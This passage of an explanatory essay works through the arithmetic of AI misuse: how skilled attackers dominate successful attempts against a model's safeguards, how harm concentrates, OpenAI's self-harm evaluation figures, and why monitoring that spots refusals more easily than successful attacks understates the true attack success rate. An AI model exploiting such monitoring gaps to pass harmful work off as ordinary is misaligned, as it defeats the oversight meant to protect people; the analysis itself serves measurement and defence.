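Suppose 9,000 of the attempts come from people who simply ask and succeed 0.1% of the time, and 1,000 come from skilled attackers who succeed 10% of the time. That gives about 109 successes, 100 of them from the skilled attackers. A small error in the number of skilled attempts would change the total far more than the same error in the number of casual attempts.

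The number of people who succeed depends on how attempts are spread among them. If 10,000 people make one attempt each, with a 2% chance of success, about 200 of them succeed. If 100 people make 100 independent attempts each, the expected number of successes is still 200, but only about 87 people succeed. The harm can be concentrated further. One criminal group in Anthropic's September report stole data belonging to about 200 organizations by breaking into a single software provider.

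In OpenAI's mental health tests, an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide scored the new GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the behavior OpenAI wanted. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million people, which gives about 120,000 people a week, is therefore not a valid estimate of how many receive a poor response. OpenAI also estimates that such failures fell by 65% in live traffic, but without the rate before or after, that figure can't be turned into a number of people either.

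Counting real attempts can understate the success rate, because a refused request is often easier to recognize than a successful attack that looks like ordinary work. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If monitoring detects 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, the developer will see 840 attempts, 30 of them successful. The measured success rate will be 3.6%, while the true rate is 10%.
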